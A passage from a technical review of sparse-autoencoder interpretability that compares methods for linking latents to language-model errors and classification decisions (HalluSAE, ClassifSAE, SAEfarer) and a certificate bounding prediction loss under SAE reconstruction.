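where $f_i$ is the latent's activation, $d_i$ its decoder direction, and $u_{\text{wrong}}$ and $u_{\text{right}}$ are the vectors the model uses to score the wrong and the right token. $C_i$ estimates how far the latent directly favours the wrong token over the right one, ignoring anything the later layers do with it.

A logistic regression on the top 100 latents reached an AUC of 0.93 on questions from the training dataset and 0.80 on another dataset. With 100 random latents from the same layers, it reached 0.76 and 0.68. Some of the chosen latents seem to match particular mistakes. One fired when the model gave 1993 as the year regardless of the question, and another fired when the model confused pairs of famous people such as Tolkien and Rowling.

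Chen and colleagues call their latents "mechanistically responsible" for errors. Their evidence is the attribution score and the classifier's accuracy, and they mention interventions as a promising next step.

Nourbakhsh and colleagues adapted the method to Gemma 3, using the two layers they had already analysed for each model. Their classifiers had an average AUROC of 0.775, compared with 0.761 for classifiers on random active latents, so almost any hundred active latents would have predicted errors about as well. They did not search for the best layers, so this small gap doesn't refute the much larger gap in the original study. But it shows that a detector's accuracy may reveal very little about the particular latents it uses.

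Of the 711 latents with a nonzero weight in these classifiers, 679 (95.5%) failed the screen in every setting where the method chose them. They may fail partly because they fire often, since latents that fire rarely pass the screen more easily. The HalluSAE latents used in the interventions were typically active on 58% of prompts, compared with about 0.13% for the other two groups. Still, the 95.5% failure rate is well above the 59% expected from independent percentiles in a single setting.

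Intervening on the HalluSAE latents at the final token moved the margin by 1.76 on average, more than seven times as much as intervening on random latents. But it corrected 0.332% of wrong answers, compared with 0.347% for random latents. The margin also did not reliably move in the direction the attribution score predicted.

An intervention can change the margin a lot without changing the answer if the model gives another letter a much higher logit. For example, if the correct letter trails by 8 logits, raising the margin by 1.76 multiplies the letter's odds by almost six but raises its probability only from about 0.03% to 0.2%. This seems to have been the usual case, because these interventions changed the correct letter's probability by only half a percentage point on average.

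A latent can therefore predict errors and strongly influence the output without explaining the errors. To explain a mistake, it would also have to push towards the wrong answer the model chose, and still do so when the same question is in another format. Neither the HalluSAE latents nor those that passed the screen met these conditions.

### Copying a language model's own labels

The results are more encouraging for language models fine-tuned to classify text. In *Unveiling Decision-Making in LLMs for Text Classification*, Le Bail, Dentan and colleagues (2025) aim to find the concepts that such a model uses. Their method, ClassifSAE, trains the SAE and a linear classifier together. The classifier takes only a small set of latents as input and learns to reproduce the label that the language model assigned, whether or not that label is correct.

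The training objective has three parts:

$$\lambda_1 L_{\text{reconstruction}} + \lambda_2 L_{\text{label}} + \lambda_3 L_{\text{rate}}$$

The first part rewards accurate reconstruction of the activations, the second rewards copying the language model's label, and the third penalises latents that fire on more than a tenth of the texts. Le Bail and colleagues set $\lambda_2$ to 1 and the other two to 0.01. They trained the SAE only on texts from the classification task, reading one token per text, either the token just before the label or, in models such as BERT, a special summary token.

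They evaluated 20 latents per model with two measures. Let $y(x)$ be the label that the language model gives when its later layers receive the activation vector $x$, and let $\hat{x}$ be the reconstruction from the 20 latents alone. *Recovery accuracy* is the share of texts whose label survives when the reconstruction replaces the original activations:

$$P\big(y(\hat{x}) = y(x)\big)$$

The *conditional label-flip rate* of latent $i$ is the share of texts whose label changes when they remove that latent from the reconstruction, counting only texts on which it fires:

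$$P\big(y(\hat{x} - f_i d_i) \neq y(\hat{x}) \;\big|\; f_i > 0\big)$$

The condition keeps the measure from undervaluing latents that fire rarely but matter when they do, as averaged importance scores can.

Le Bail and colleagues compared ClassifSAE with a plain SAE, from which they selected 20 latents after training. They also compared it with HI-Concept, which Zhao, Joty and colleagues designed to avoid concepts that merely correlate with a model's output (*Explaining Language Models' Predictions with High-Impact Concepts*, 2023). HI-Concept learns directions in the activations, and its training objective directly rewards concepts whose removal changes the language model's output.

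The next table averages the results over four datasets of news, film reviews and tweets. Coherence measures the similarity in meaning between texts that activate a latent, according to a separate sentence-embedding model. Higher values are better.

| Language model | Flips: plain SAE | Flips: ClassifSAE | Flips: HI-Concept | Coherence: plain SAE | Coherence: ClassifSAE | Coherence: HI-Concept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
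| BERT | 2.0% | 9.9% | 29.7% | 0.31 | 0.45 | 0.18 |
| DeBERTa-v3 | 3.4% | 14.0% | 33.8% | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Pythia 410M | 2.0% | 14.5% | 16.8% | 0.27 | 0.38 | 0.14 |
| Pythia 1B | 4.3% | 14.9% | 16.8% | 0.22 | 0.40 | 0.11 |
| GPT-J | 9.0% | 12.0% | 26.2% | 0.15 | 0.47 | 0.06 |
| Mistral 7B | 11.6% | 11.3% | 16.4% | 0.06 | 0.42 | 0.07 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 16.0% | 17.6% | 7.3% | 0.07 | 0.37 | 0.10 |

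ClassifSAE had a higher flip rate than the plain SAE on every language model except Mistral, where the two were about equal. The gap was also small on Llama. Mistral and Llama are the two largest models, and the only ones that Le Bail and colleagues adapted with a learned prompt instead of fine-tuning the weights.

HI-Concept had the highest flip rate on every model except Llama, as expected, because it is trained to produce large changes. ClassifSAE never runs the language model's later layers during training, so its flip rate is a more independent test. Its classifier learned only correlations, but because it was trained to reproduce the model's own labels, the resulting latents had considerable influence on those labels.

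ClassifSAE's latents are more coherent partly because they fire less often. They fired on about 9% of texts, compared with 18–45% for the plain SAE and 39–62% for HI-Concept. A latent that fires on most of a news dataset will fire on articles about unrelated subjects. When Le Bail and colleagues removed parts of the method on Pythia 1B, they found that most of the gain in coherence came from the penalty on frequent firing, and most of the gain in influence came from training with the classifier.

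A high flip rate can also reflect a poor reconstruction. On tweet sentiment with Llama, the plain SAE had a flip rate of about 29%, compared with 20% for ClassifSAE. But its reconstruction preserved only about 70% of the original labels, compared with 93% for ClassifSAE. A poor reconstruction may leave many texts close to the boundary between two labels, where removing almost any latent could change the predicted label. Flip rates are therefore best read alongside recovery accuracy.

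In one example, Le Bail and colleagues use the latents that fired to explain why Pythia 1B labelled a report on an Olympic basketball match as world news instead of sport. Two sports latents fired, but so did a world-news latent, apparently because the report began with "(AFP) AFP", the name of a news agency. They conclude that the world-news latent led to the wrong label. To test that directly, one could delete the agency's name, or only the latent, and check whether the label changes to sport.

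Their results support the choice of latents more than the use of importance scores. The flip rates in the table are averages over 20 latents, so we cannot tell from them whether the latents with the largest classifier weights also caused the most flips.

### Why the two settings give different results

The flip rates of 10–18% are not directly comparable with the correction rate of 0.189%. Nourbakhsh and colleagues edited one latent and left the rest of the activation vector intact, including whatever the SAE had failed to capture. Le Bail and colleagues kept only 20 latents and then removed one of them. If two latents carry the same information and only one is among the 20, removing it eliminates that information, whereas in the original activations the other latent would still supply it. Their measure therefore shows how much the label depends on a latent within a simplified version of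 the model.

The training targets differ too, because whether an answer is wrong also depends on the answer key and the difficulty of the question. The label "Sport" is the same for every news article, so a latent with a fixed decoder direction can push towards it every time. In a multiple-choice test, the correct letter changes with the question and the order of the answers. A latent that always promotes the letter B would correct some answers and spoil others, so one shouldn't expect a single latent to promote wrong answers in general.

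Le Bail and colleagues also read the activations just before the model's last block or its classification layer. Little computation remains after that point, so information that predicts the label is less likely to go unused. Nourbakhsh and colleagues used somewhat earlier layers and made many of their edits at tokens in the question or options, which can affect the final token only through attention. When Le Bail and colleagues applied ClassifSAE to earlier layers of two models, recovery accuracy generally fell. They did not report flip rates by layer, which would show how much of the influence depends on closeness to the output.

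Explanations close to the output may identify the last steps of a decision without showing how the model reached it. For example, a latent that fires once the model already represents an article as "sport" can have a large effect on the label but reveal little about what in the article led to it.

### Finding latents linked to errors

SAEfarer, the tool from *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, can help users of a fine-tuned language model choose which latents to examine first. For each latent, it tabulates the true and predicted labels of the texts on which the latent fires. A user can then rank latents by the share of these texts that show a particular mistake, such as technology texts that the model labelled as business.

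Five PhD students who work on interpretability tried the tool on a BERT model that sorts news articles, and gave the tool an average usability score of 79 out of 100. They liked the rankings but had trouble interpreting some latents. Some students found latents with high error rates where the model's mistakes seemed reasonable. The tool showed only short snippets, so they could not tell whether the model or the human label was wrong.

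The rankings ignore how strongly a latent fires. One latent in the paper fires most strongly on nuclear weapons and more weakly on international conflict in general, but every text counts equally towards its error rate. The paper also acknowledges that the rankings do not show causal impact. A natural next step would be to remove a latent and measure how often the labels flip, as Le Bail and colleagues did.

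### Certifying the SAE as a whole

An explanation based on latents also assumes that the SAE preserves the information the model uses. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026), in *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?*, propose a certificate for this. They replace the activations at one layer with the SAE's reconstruction, run the remaining layers, and measure how well the model predicts the next token. They then derive an upper limit on the original model's average prediction loss, $R(M)$:

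$$R(M) \le R(h) + \epsilon + \Delta\,\eta$$

Here $R(h)$ is the average loss when the model runs on a reconstruction limited to latents seen in an earlier sample of text. The term $\epsilon$ is the average difference in loss between the original model and the model running on the unrestricted reconstruction. The term $\eta$ is the probability that a new text needs a latent missing from the earlier sample, and $\Delta$ is the largest possible difference in loss. The full certificate adds an allowance for the error in estimating these quantities from a finite sample.

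Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal call the certificate informative if the limit is below the loss from guessing uniformly among all tokens, which is about 17 bits for Llama 3 8B. For the four earliest layers they tested, up to layer 16, no amount of data could bring the limit below this loss. For layer 30, the limit was 7.9 bits in a test on 10,000 short sequences. Later layers had smaller reconstruction errors, and the rest of the model amplified those errors less. The layers of GPT-2 Small differed much less, so the pattern depends on the model and its SAEs.

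But uniform guessing is a very low standard. Layer 20 of Llama also received an informative certificate, although reconstruction left the model's most likely next token unchanged in only 36% of cases. Even at layer 30, the figure was 67%. The certificate is based on average loss over general text, so a reconstruction could pass while losing the information needed for a particular task.

Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal state that the certificate does not cover the meaning or causal role of individual latents. An SAE could pass even if every description of its latents were wrong. Recovery accuracy on a given task is a more relevant check for explaining a particular decision on that task, because it measures whether the model still makes the same decision using only the latents.
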